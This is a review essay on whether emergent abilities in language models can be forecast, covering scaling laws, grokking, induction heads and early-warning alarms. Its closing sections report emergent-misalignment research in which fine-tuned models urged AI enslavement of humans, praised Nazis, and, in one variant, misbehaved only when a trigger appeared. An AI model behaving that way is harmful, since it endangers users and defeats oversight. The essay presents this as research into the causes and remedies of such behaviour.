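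Baherwani and colleagues studied when language models gain abilities during training. They used Pythia, a set of models released for research, with ten models at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained from a different random seed. In one task, the model reads the numbers from 1 to 9, then 1 to 8 again, and has to continue with 9. Every model with 160 million parameters or more learned to do this, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

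Within a single training run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next, when the network began to use the relevant earlier tokens. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain this jump, because the answer is one token long and its probability is a smooth measure. However, the evidence comes from small models and simple tasks. It also concerns jumps during training, while Wei and colleagues wrote about jumps between models of different sizes.

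Differences between random seeds could account for some jumps in ability. Developers usually train only one large model of each size, so the size at which a jump seems to occur may depend on luck. Suppose a small model has a 20 per cent chance of learning some ability, a medium one 50 per cent and a large one 80 per cent. A laboratory that trains one of each has a 32 per cent chance of seeing the ability only in the large model, and the same chance of seeing it in the medium and large models but not the small one. Two laboratories could therefore report clean jumps at different sizes and look for a cause in their data or designs when only the seeds differed.

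If a laboratory trained many models of each size, the proportion with the ability would rise smoothly from 20 to 80 per cent. A forecaster might be able to predict that proportion, but could at best give a probability that the next single model would have the ability.

### Whether a jump is emergence at all

Krakauer and colleagues argue that emergence requires a new and simpler description of a system that still predicts what the system will do. An engineer, for example, can describe flowing water by its pressure and total mass without following any molecules, and nothing sudden has to happen for this to work. So they object to treating a jump in a score as necessary for emergence or as proof of it. To claim emergence in a language model, researchers would have to show that the network had formed such simplified representations and that these were responsible for its success.

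Suppose two networks improve from 8 to 80 per cent accuracy on three-digit addition as they grow. One has stored the answers to most of the 810,000 possible sums, while the other has learned a method for carrying digits. Their accuracy jumps by the same amount, but only the second network's jump looks like emergence by this criterion.

Krakauer and colleagues also doubt that people need the word "emergent" as often as they use it. The molecules of a gas are simple and alike, but training on a vast amount of human writing gives each parameter of a language model its own value. In many cases, they argue, one could just say that the model learned a skill, such as addition. CSET takes almost the opposite view, that every ability of a neural network is emergent because programmers design only its simple structure and the training method.

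The stricter criterion is probably more useful to scientists, because it avoids Yudkowsky's complaint that the word "emergence" covers almost everything. But it doesn't settle whether anyone could have forecast the jump. A developer about to release a model needs to know, for example, whether it can find security flaws in software. The danger is much the same whether the model learned a general method or memorised many tricks.

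### Forecasts from smaller models

OpenAI published an early forecast of a specific ability in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Before the model had finished training, researchers estimated how often it would solve problems from a set of short programming tasks. They extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, using the average logarithm of the success rate, which changes more smoothly than the success rate itself. The forecast was close for the problems they tested it on. So developers can sometimes forecast an ability by choosing a smooth measure in advance.

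The same report includes a case where extrapolation failed. In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model has to judge whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, regardless of the result. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse, but GPT-4 did very well.

Successes like the coding forecast may be the exception. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of how scores depend on loss. Only 18 of them (39 per cent) improved smoothly and predictably. Some of the other 28 showed a sudden breakthrough, but others had very noisy scores, showed no trend, changed direction or got worse as the models improved, so jumps are only one of the ways these forecasts fail.

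Small changes to a test can also change the trend. On a set of common-sense questions, scores changed direction in one group's models but followed a clean curve in another's. The two groups had used different numbers of answer choices, among other things. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's models showed no trend because their losses were too similar to reveal it. Lourie and colleagues conclude that researchers should check for a predictable trend in their own setting before relying on one. They drew their evidence from two projects and may have missed biases that the projects share.

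Forecasts seem more reliable when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have equal abilities when their losses are equal, even if their sizes and designs differ. Du and colleagues had found much the same.

Models trained with different random seeds can have nearly the same loss even if only one has learned a particular skill, because a single skill may barely affect the loss. Suppose only one token in 100,000 requires the skill, and learning it reduces the loss on those tokens from 5 to 0.1. The average loss over all tokens then falls by about 0.00005, too little to notice. The models could still do equally well on a broad exam, because it draws on many skills and whether a model happens to learn any one of them has little effect on its score.

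Even if models trained on the same data always had the same abilities at the same loss, developers could not use this to predict which abilities a model would have at a loss that no model has reached yet.

### How tuning can hide a scaling law

Some forecasts fail because researchers did not tune their small models' training settings, such as how much to adjust the parameters at each step, well enough. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. Using results from only 4 combinations of settings per model size, they saw no scaling law. With 16, they still could not estimate one reliably. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

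Small models are more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, about 8 per cent of combinations of settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28 per cent at 134 million. Someone who tries four combinations at random therefore has only about a 28 per cent chance of finding a good one for the smaller model, but a 73 per cent chance for the larger. Many of the small models will look worse than they could be, by varying amounts, and this noise hides the curve.

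Poor tuning may be one reason people have thought that small models are of little use for predicting large ones. A researcher who tried only four combinations of settings would have found the loss unpredictable, even though it followed a scaling law.

However, these results concern loss, and the largest model tested was about 650 times smaller than GPT-3. Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors add up when researchers extrapolate, so they recommend using small models to learn how a design behaves as it grows rather than relying on an exact forecast.

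### Forecasts without a formula

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to forecast accuracy instead of seeking one formula for every task. The network learned from 144 training runs of models with up to a billion parameters. Given the first 20 per cent of a new run, it forecast the model's accuracy on 66 tasks for the rest of the run, with an average error of 1.99 percentage points.

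For comparison, Hu and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each task. The curves were off by 3.56 points on average, even with the true loss at each later point as input. Their errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar families of models as on new runs of familiar ones.

An error of two points is less impressive on tests where a simple guess also comes close. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, always guessing the average accuracy of earlier models would have been off by 3.9 points, while the network was off by 2.0. On HellaSwag, a test of how everyday situations continue, the same guess would have been off by 6.6 points and the network by only 0.5.

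The network predicts a model's abilities without explaining them. It also needs data from the beginning of a training run, so a developer could use it to decide whether to continue training a model, but not to learn what the model will be able to do before training starts.

### What forecasters expected and what happened

Overall performance is generally easier to predict than particular abilities. Hu and colleagues note that loss, and scores averaged over many subjects, tend to follow smooth curves even though individual tasks behave very differently. Abilities that appeared suddenly but at different model sizes would produce this pattern. In a benchmark that averages 100 skills, each new skill would raise the score by only one point, so a forecaster could extend the curve without knowing which skill will come next.

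Eric Michaud and colleagues have proposed that predicting text consists of many separate subtasks, and that larger language models learn more of them. A task that requires several of these subtasks would become possible only once a model had learned all of those. Schaeffer and colleagues find the idea very interesting but think it needs more study.

People who forecast from judgement have often underestimated progress. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, has run competitions in which people forecast benchmark scores for money. According to CSET, the forecasts made in 2021 for 2022 were far too low. Forecasters expected the best score on a set of competition mathematics problems to be about 13 per cent, but the actual figure was about 50 per cent. CSET says the forecasts made in 2022 for 2023 were much more accurate.

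That score came from Minerva, a Google model that had extra training on mathematical text and wrote out its working before answering. Someone extrapolating from successively larger earlier models would probably have failed to predict it too, because they would have been assuming that developers would keep using the same methods. Some new methods don't require training. CSET notes that asking an existing model to think step by step can make it much better at mathematics, so people may not know what a model can do until well after its release.

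The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasts from a tournament it held in 2022 with what happened later. Superforecasters, chosen for their accuracy on earlier questions, gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025.

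One such result can't show that 8.6 per cent was the wrong probability, since unlikely things sometimes happen. But the institute found that participants had also underestimated progress on the other AI benchmarks it checked. Errors that mostly go in one direction are easier to correct than random ones, so forecasters could have done better by expecting faster progress, even without an explanation for any of the new abilities.

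## Whether mechanisms found inside neural networks predict new results

Forecasters can extend a curve, or correct for their past errors, without knowing why a network gains an ability. Someone who has found the mechanism behind the ability should be able to do more, such as predict the result of an experiment that nobody has run. Researchers have had several years to try this on two surprising phenomena. One is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns the rule behind them. The other is the sudden appearance, early in training, of the ability to continue patterns from earlier in a text.

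### A rule learned long after the examples

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to fill in tables of modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so that 9 plus 5 is 2 on a twelve-hour clock. They used 97 numbers and gave the network each one as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

Their best-known network was trained on half of the examples in the division table. Within 1,000 training steps it got almost all of them right. Its score on the other half, which it never saw in training, stayed close to chance for about 100,000 steps. Then the score began to climb, and after nearly a million steps it was almost perfect. A researcher who stopped at 50,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

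Power and colleagues could describe the delay but not explain it. On one table, when the network trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the entries, removing 1 per cent of the table from the training data increased the median time to learn the rule by 40 to 50 per cent. If each cut added 45 per cent, five cuts would make the time more than six times as long. Like a scaling law, this trend can support a forecast, but it doesn't show what happens inside the network while it appears to make no progress.

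### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how one network solves such a task. It was a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, and it learned addition on a clock with 113 numbers from 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. In outline, the trained network adds a and b like this:

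1. It represents each number as a point on a circle. On the simplest such circle, each number is 360/113, or about 3.19, degrees further round than the one before.
2. It adds the two angles, using the school formula cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching formula for the sine.
3. For every possible answer c, it calculates the cosine of the difference between the angle of c and the combined angle. The cosine is 1 for the right answer and smaller for all the others.

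For example, the angles of 100 and 50 are 318.6 and 159.3 degrees, which add up to 477.9. Subtracting a full turn of 360 degrees leaves 117.9, which is the angle of 37. This is the right answer, because 150 is 37 more than 113.

One circle would not separate the answers well, since the right answer, 37, would score 1 and 38 would score 0.998. The network Nanda and colleagues examined uses five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as far apart as on the simplest circle. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and an answer one too high scores about −2.

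Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's calculation. Removing any one of the five circles from the output greatly increased the loss. Removing everything except the five circles lowered it by 70 per cent, so the rest had only been adding noise. Their account passes Woodward's test because it gives correct answers about what the network would do if it were different. It holds for networks like this one, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that other training settings can lead to a different mechanism.

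They then went back through the training run to see when the mechanism had formed. An epoch is one pass through all the training examples.

| Epochs | Inside the network | Score on new sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the examples | Low |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The circles gradually form | Low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers fade | Jumps to nearly 100 per cent |

The network seemed stuck for 8,000 epochs while the mechanism was forming. Someone measuring how well it did with only its five circles, or without them, could have seen the jump coming. Nanda and colleagues made these measurements, but they knew which five circles to use because they had examined the finished network. They also write that they have no general way to predict when such a jump will happen.

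Later theory may reduce this dependence on hindsight. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies a simpler two-layer network and attributes the circles that network learns to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, which roughly means that they depend on its random starting values. If the same holds for transformers, researchers might be able to tell from an untrained network which circles are likely to form.

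### Two effects derived from an account of grokking

Nanda and colleagues' mechanism shows how the network adds, but not why training replaces memorised answers that already work. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed a reason. It depends on weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. With weight decay, training lowers the sum

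prediction loss + (α / 2) × (sum of the squared parameters)

where α is the strength of the weight decay. Two methods may both get the training examples right, but one may need smaller parameters to give equally confident answers. Varma and colleagues call that method more efficient. In their account, the network memorises first because memorising is quick to learn. The general method forms more slowly, but it is more efficient, so training can lower the sum further by strengthening it and letting the memorised answers fade.

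Varma and colleagues also argued that memorising gets less efficient as the training set grows, because the network has to store every extra example, while a general method gets the extra examples right without any change. Suppose storing one example takes one unit of parameter size, and the general method takes 1,000 units however many examples there are. Memorising then takes less parameter size than the general method below 1,000 examples and more above it. They call this crossover point the critical dataset size.

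To check this, they trained networks on sums with random answers, which a network can only memorise. These networks needed larger parameters to reach the same confidence when they had more examples to memorise. The number of examples made no difference for networks that had learned the general method.

From the crossover, they predicted an effect that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported. If a network has already learned the rule and its training continues on fewer examples than the critical number, memorising becomes more efficient, so the network should lose the rule and go back to memorising. They called this ungrokking. The theory also implies that the strength of the weight decay, α, should not affect how much the network loses, because α multiplies the penalty on both methods equally.

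The experiments agreed with both predictions. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the sums until they made no mistakes, then continued training them on only some of those sums. When the number of sums kept was below a certain level, the score on the sums left out fell from near perfect to near zero, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. Neural networks often lose old skills when they train on new material, but these networks lost the rule while training only on examples they had already seen, all of which were consistent with it. Varma and colleagues found the same effect on other tasks.

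Near the critical size, the two methods should be about equally efficient, and the network might settle on a mixture. It would then improve late in training but never get everything right. Varma and colleagues called this semi-grokking and looked for it in 200 runs, with ten seeds at each of 20 sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least six runs showed it clearly, and one of these ended with 83 per cent of new sums right. Many others stayed at a middling score for millions of epochs before learning the rule completely.

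Ungrokking is a better test of the theory than semi-grokking. If the networks had kept the rule when trained on very few examples, that would have been strong evidence against the theory. A failure to find semi-grokking would hardly have counted against it, because Varma and colleagues admit that the theory also allowed the network to settle on one method or the other.

The predictions and the results appeared in the same paper, so readers have to trust the researchers about which came first. By Worrall's standard the order matters little, because the researchers set out to explain a late rise in the score, and many theories could fit that rise without implying that the score would collapse when examples are removed.

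### Later work on what drives the delay

Varma and colleagues' theory relies on weight decay, but Power and colleagues trained their best-known network without it. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suggest that training without weight decay also favours efficient methods, but more weakly, which would explain why grokking gets slower with less weight decay but can still happen with none. This suggestion is reasonable, but it only explains known results until someone derives a new prediction from it.

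Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) had already used a rival account to produce grokking in tasks with images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it in arithmetic. Their paper, *Omnigrok*, traces grokking to the overall size of a network's parameters, which affects its loss on training examples and on new ones differently. Varma and colleagues consider these results consistent with their own theory, since large starting parameters could be one reason a general method develops slowly.

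Newer work on how long the delay lasts gives the idea of weight decay some support. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) derives a delay that is inversely proportional to the weight decay, if the parameters shrink by the same proportion each time. It reports these results for ten seeds per setting:

| Weight decay | Runs that learned the rule | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
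| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – |

Raising weight decay tenfold, from 0.1 to 1.0, made learning about six times as fast, so the formula is only approximate in that range. It fails at 2.0 and above, where weight decay seems to shrink the weights too strongly for the network to learn the rule reliably. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) supports a different part of the theory. It finds that networks with about 12,000 parameters need a minimum share of the data, and identifies this threshold with Varma and colleagues' critical dataset size.

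Other studies dispute that the size of the parameters is what matters. The experiments in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) kept the overall size fixed, and the networks still learned the rule quickly with every seed. The paper concludes that what matters is how large each training adjustment is relative to the parameters. Weight decay would then speed up grokking only because shrinking the parameters makes each adjustment relatively larger. Varma and colleagues could still be right, because a more efficient method would also achieve a lower loss when the parameter size is fixed.

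*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) argues that parameter size plays a causal role in grokking, but it cites a finding by Golechha that seems to count against this. Networks trained on handwritten digits and film reviews grokked without weight decay, while their parameters were growing. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) also finds delayed generalization without weight decay, in a simplified statistical model.

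*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) questions whether a late jump in score always means that a network has learned a general method. It studied transformers that had to combine memorised facts, and found that networks that had grokked followed the same internal steps as those that had not. In some cases the score jumped even though the expected mechanism never formed.

Weight decay therefore seems to be one of several influences on the delay. These findings weaken the prediction of ungrokking less, because it concerns how many examples a network needs rather than how long it takes to learn.

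### Two attention heads that continue a pattern

Induction heads form in language models trained on ordinary text, whereas grokking happens in small networks trained on artificial tasks. An attention head is a part of a transformer that gives weight to certain earlier tokens at each token and passes on information from them. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two such heads continue a repeated pattern.

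Suppose a story mentions Mrs Dursley, and the word "Mrs" appears again some lines later. A previous-token head in an early layer has added to each token a record of the token before it, so the first token of "Dursley" carries the record "after Mrs". At the second "Mrs", an induction head in a later layer attends to the token with that record and makes the model more likely to predict that token next. The two heads can do this with any pair of tokens, including those in a name that never appeared in the training text.

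Induction heads help with in-context learning, in which a model uses earlier parts of a text to better predict what comes next. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the difference between the loss on the 50th token of a text and the loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, the difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens into training. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in a text as early on. Induction heads formed during the same period of training.

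During this change, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" in the opening of a Harry Potter novel, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter". Until then, "Dursley" had followed "Mrs", so the models predicted "Dursley" again, which is the mistake a mechanism for copying patterns should cause.

The timing alone does not prove that induction heads cause the improvement, since something else could produce both. Olsson and colleagues therefore derived a prediction from the mechanism. A model with one layer cannot form an induction head, because the information from a previous-token head has to reach a later layer. In-context learning had hardly developed in such models. Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that the label by which attention heads find a token could include the label of the token before it:

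new label = s × own label + (1 − s) × previous token's label

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns. A single layer is now enough, so if induction heads are the cause, one-layer models should develop in-context learning as well. They did, and models with more layers developed it earlier than before. This is a test of the same kind as ungrokking, because it concerns networks that nobody had trained when the mechanism was first described.

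When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared. They did not run this experiment on their largest models, and they call the evidence for those models correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extended the experiment to somewhat larger models. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted the next token in artificial sequences no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

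Theorists have also begun to calculate how long induction heads take to form. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a modified transformer on a simplified task and found that this time grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length should make it about four times as long. If the result also holds for ordinary transformers, a developer could measure the time in one run and use it to estimate the time for longer texts.

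### Moving attention patterns to an earlier checkpoint

Baherwani and colleagues found abrupt jumps in the abilities of Pythia models, so they could ask what a model lacks just before a jump. They took the first checkpoint that could solve a task and the one before it, usually 1,000 training steps earlier. They gave both the same text, recorded how strongly each attention head in the later model attended to each token, and imposed that pattern on the same head in the earlier model, leaving the rest of that model unchanged.

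Giving the earlier model the attention patterns of the 16 most influential heads closed most of the gap in the probability of the right answer. In the number-repetition task, these heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that copied, and the model needed both. The earlier model could therefore already perform most of the other computation required, and mainly lacked the right attention patterns. Baherwani and colleagues chose the heads for their effect on the same text they used to measure the result, so the improvement would probably be somewhat smaller on new examples.

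The experiment explains a jump after the fact, because the attention patterns come from the later model. Baherwani and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial tasks where they knew the right pattern in advance. In one task, the model had to predict the next row of a cellular automaton by finding a few neighbouring cells in the previous row. With rows of 512 cells, ordinary models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the right cells from the start, the models began to learn after about 100 steps, whatever the row length.

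This supports a prediction about what would speed up learning, at least when someone already knows what the model should attend to. Ordinary language usually has no single correct pattern.

### Forecasts for individual training runs

None of these experiments predicts when a particular model will gain an ability. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a single-author preprint, Howe (2026) tried to do that for induction. The main experiments use two-layer models trained on artificial languages with a single graphics card.

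Howe trained 30 models with identical settings and different seeds. He counted the ability as present once a model's loss on a repeated sequence was at least 2 lower than on its first appearance, which means giving the right token roughly seven times the probability. The models reached this point between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Without information about the individual runs, the best forecast would have been the same step for every model. Forecasting the midpoint, step 6,525, would have been wrong by up to 875 steps.

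Since an induction head depends on a previous-token head, Howe used the formation of the previous-token head as an alarm. The ability appeared 825 to 1,125 steps later, with a median of 975. He compared this with an alarm based on the training loss, using the best threshold he could find after the fact. Both alarms ranked the 30 runs almost perfectly by when they would gain the ability, with the same rank correlation of 0.977. But the loss alarm came a median of only 50 steps before the ability appeared, and in at least one run it came 25 steps after.

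Howe had registered the ranking as his measure of success, and the mechanism had no advantage by that measure. He reports this as a failure of his test design. The ranking is a poor measure because an alarm that goes off during every jump would also rank the runs correctly.

Howe then fixed the rule before training any of the test models. It forecast that the ability would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. The forecast was right in all 10 new runs with a wider model and less repetition in the text, and in 9 of 10 with a new artificial language. These samples are small, and ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 70 per cent. Still, the forecasts were precise enough to be proved wrong, and he had recorded them beforehand, though in his own public repository rather than with an independent registry.

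The fixed delay failed when Howe changed the pace of training. Halving either the size of each training adjustment or the amount of text per step more than doubled the delay. Looking back over 80 runs, he noticed that the alarm usually came about 84 per cent of the way to the ability, so he replaced the fixed delay with a range from 1.11 to 1.36 times the step at which the alarm came. If the alarm came at step 5,000, the new rule would forecast the ability between steps 5,550 and 6,800. The rule was right in all five new runs he trained to test it, although this range is about four times as wide as the old one.

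Howe does not know why the alarm comes at that point. He used the mechanism to decide which part of the network to watch, but he estimated the delay by fitting it to earlier runs, as one fits a scaling law. His forecasts therefore depend partly on a regularity that nobody has explained yet.

### A language built to fool the alarm

A forecaster also needs to know how often false alarms occur. Howe trained models that could not gain the ability, either because their text never repeated itself or because they had only one layer. The alarm never went off in these runs in the original language. This is less reassuring than it seems, because previous-token heads are of little use in that language unless text repeats.

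He designed a language in which the previous token always helps to predict the next one. He expected previous-token heads to form in every model, even one that could never learn to continue repeated patterns. In all 10 runs in which that ability was blocked, the heads triggered a false warning that it would emerge.

Olsson and colleagues' account explains the failure. Induction requires a previous-token head, but having one is not enough, just as untreated syphilis is not enough for paresis. Howe's alarm detected one necessary part of the mechanism and relied on the assumption that the rest would follow.

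His remedy was to require two signals at the same time, the previous-token head and a slight improvement in the model's predictions when text repeated. The second signal comes from the model's behaviour rather than from inside the network, and it also gave some false alarms when used alone. Together, the two signals gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In the ten runs that gained the ability, the combined alarm came a median of 1,900 steps in advance.

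Across both kinds of language, Howe counts no false alarms from the combined rule in 33 blocked runs, but a true false-alarm rate of nearly one in ten could still produce that result by chance. He also chose languages in which he understood what might mislead the alarm, and ordinary text could mislead it in ways nobody has thought of.

Howe's attempts to forecast grokking went less well. In one set of image-recognition networks, the overall size of the parameters gave useful warning in ordinary runs, but gave none once he changed the training so that size and learning were no longer linked. Another signal, which needed no knowledge of the right answers, seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. In a preregistered follow-up, it raised false alarms and turned out to have mostly been detecting Howe's own changes to the training.

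### Abilities that nobody has named

Howe's tests show that an explanation of an ability found after the fact can later be used to forecast the same ability. Researchers had found induction heads in trained models and identified their parts. Four years after Olsson and colleagues' paper, Howe could use one of those parts to estimate when a new model would gain the ability. This approach depended on having a name for the ability from the start. Without one, researchers would have had no test to show when it had appeared and no mechanism in which to look for an early sign.

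In *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Kendiukhov (2025) compares studying finished models to an autopsy and argues that researchers who study training could spot the early signs of unsafe behaviour and intervene before it develops. Induction heads are an encouraging example but an unusually easy one, because they appear in many models, perform a simple operation, and have a known part that forms first.

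Howe found the same order in three families of publicly released models that he had not trained. In one of them, OLMo-2, the previous-token head was present after a billion tokens of training, but the ability was not. The ability was present at the next checkpoint he examined, after 21 billion tokens. Because the checkpoints are so far apart, and there is usually only one run per model, this evidence can show the order of events but can't test a forecast for an individual run.

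The developer of a very large model faces the same difficulty. Howe could train 30 copies to measure the usual delay, and more copies with the ability blocked to count false alarms. A laboratory that trains one model at enormous cost has neither set of copies. He suggests building a library of smaller training runs in which an ability is blocked by removing the text it needs. For most of the abilities that worry people, though, researchers would first have to find a part of the mechanism that forms early, and Howe writes that no such part is known.

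## When several explanations fit the same surprise

Howe had one well-tested explanation to work from. Other surprises, such as the swaying of the Millennium Bridge, have had several, each with some evidence behind it. Emergent misalignment is another such surprise. A language model learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then behaves badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers have found many ways to cause and remove the effect, but they still disagree about why the bad behaviour spreads.

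### From insecure code to harmful advice

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a small set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to a request for help with Python by writing code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some claimed that AI should enslave humans. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, the model listed leading Nazis.

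The team found this by accident. *On emergent misalignment* quotes Jan Betley explaining that they had trained the models for an earlier project on whether models can describe their own behaviour. The models rated themselves as poorly aligned with human values, so the team checked whether they were.

Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6 per cent of answers to 48 preregistered questions were. The lower figure is the better guide to how far the effect spreads.

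Betley and colleagues also varied the training examples:

| Training examples | Answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code that the user did not ask for | Sometimes harmful |
| Secure code | Not harmful |
| Insecure code that the user wants for a computer security class | Mostly not harmful |
| Insecure code only when a trigger appears in the request | Harmful only when the trigger appears |
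| Lists of numbers with bad associations, such as 666 | Sometimes harmful |

The code in the third row has the same flaws as the code in the first row, so the flaws alone can't be the cause.

### A measurement of surprise

Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who did not know the results. The team gave them a long list of possible findings, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. Owain Evans, who led the work, reported that the respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

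This design avoids the problem Fischhoff found, because nobody had to remember or imagine not knowing the outcome. The evidence is still limited, and Evans calls it "a little survey" in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. Rating a result as surprising is also different from giving it a probability. Someone could be surprised by every item on a list and still expect fine-tuning on insecure code to do some kind of wider damage.

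After publication, many people said the result was obvious. When one of them was told about the survey, he replied that he disagreed with the researchers in it. Another commentator, Colin Fraser, said he had predicted the result and was surprised anyway. He had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would change others unpredictably. This was correct, but nobody could have deduced from it that a model trained on insecure code would praise Hitler.

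Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he would not have predicted the result, but in the same comment he offered an explanation. He suggested that the model has one central distinction between good and evil, and that the training had reversed it.

### An explanation that failed a test

Fraser's own explanation was easier to test. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to write secure code and to avoid harmful advice. He suggested that fine-tuning it to write insecure code might have reversed the rest of that training too, and proposed repeating the experiment on a model without the earlier training.

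Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, came close to doing this. They used a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on bad advice made this version about as misaligned as it made the ordinary one. This counts against Fraser's explanation, although OpenAI had still trained the model to be a helpful assistant, and the fine-tuning could still have reversed that training.

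The result is also a problem for the simplest version of the idea in Giordani's *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training, because a model can't lose training it never had. But safety training may still offer some protection. When Wang and colleagues rewarded models for bad answers instead of giving them examples to copy, the models without safety training became substantially more misaligned than those with it.

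### Features that turn the behaviour up and down

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI proposed that fine-tuning strengthens a bad character, or persona, that the model had already learned from its original training text. To test this, they compared the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature is a direction in the space of possible activations.

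The researchers ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activity had increased on a set of test questions, and kept the top 1,000. They then steered the original model with each one, which means adding some of the feature's direction to the model's activations. Ten features stood out because adding them made the original model misaligned and subtracting them made misaligned models behave better. The strongest is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others respond to sarcasm.

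Wang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a bad persona because the persona makes that advice more probable, which lowers the loss, and that the same persona also affects answers on other subjects. In support, they found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored zero for misalignment. The score rose with more bad examples. The feature could therefore serve as a warning, but they had chosen it by studying models that were already misaligned.

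Soligo, Turner and colleagues found something similar in 2025 without a sparse autoencoder. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo's team averaged the activations during misaligned answers and during aligned answers, then subtracted one average from the other. Adding the resulting direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from several differently trained models made them more aligned.

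These two accounts are compatible. Soligo and colleagues describe a direction that controls the behaviour, while Wang and colleagues also say what their directions represent. Steering with the "toxic persona" feature would work just as well if that turned out to be a poor label for it.

Inferring the cause from what removes the behaviour is riskier, because a remedy can work even if its absence didn't cause the problem. In December 2025 OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported on features that become less active after fine-tuning on bad advice. Restoring one of them, which is strongly active at the start of every assistant reply, reduced misalignment to below 1 per cent in all the misaligned models. But suppressing such features in the original model often did little to make it misaligned.

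The persona account has held up in other models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested four models whose parameters are public. By steering single features, they produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in aligned models and made misaligned models behave nearly normally. They then searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

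### Why a narrow lesson spreads

A persona feature explains how bad behaviour on different subjects is connected, but not why training activates it instead of just teaching the model to write bad code. Evans argues that a generally malicious assistant is a more likely character than one who is malicious only when writing Python.

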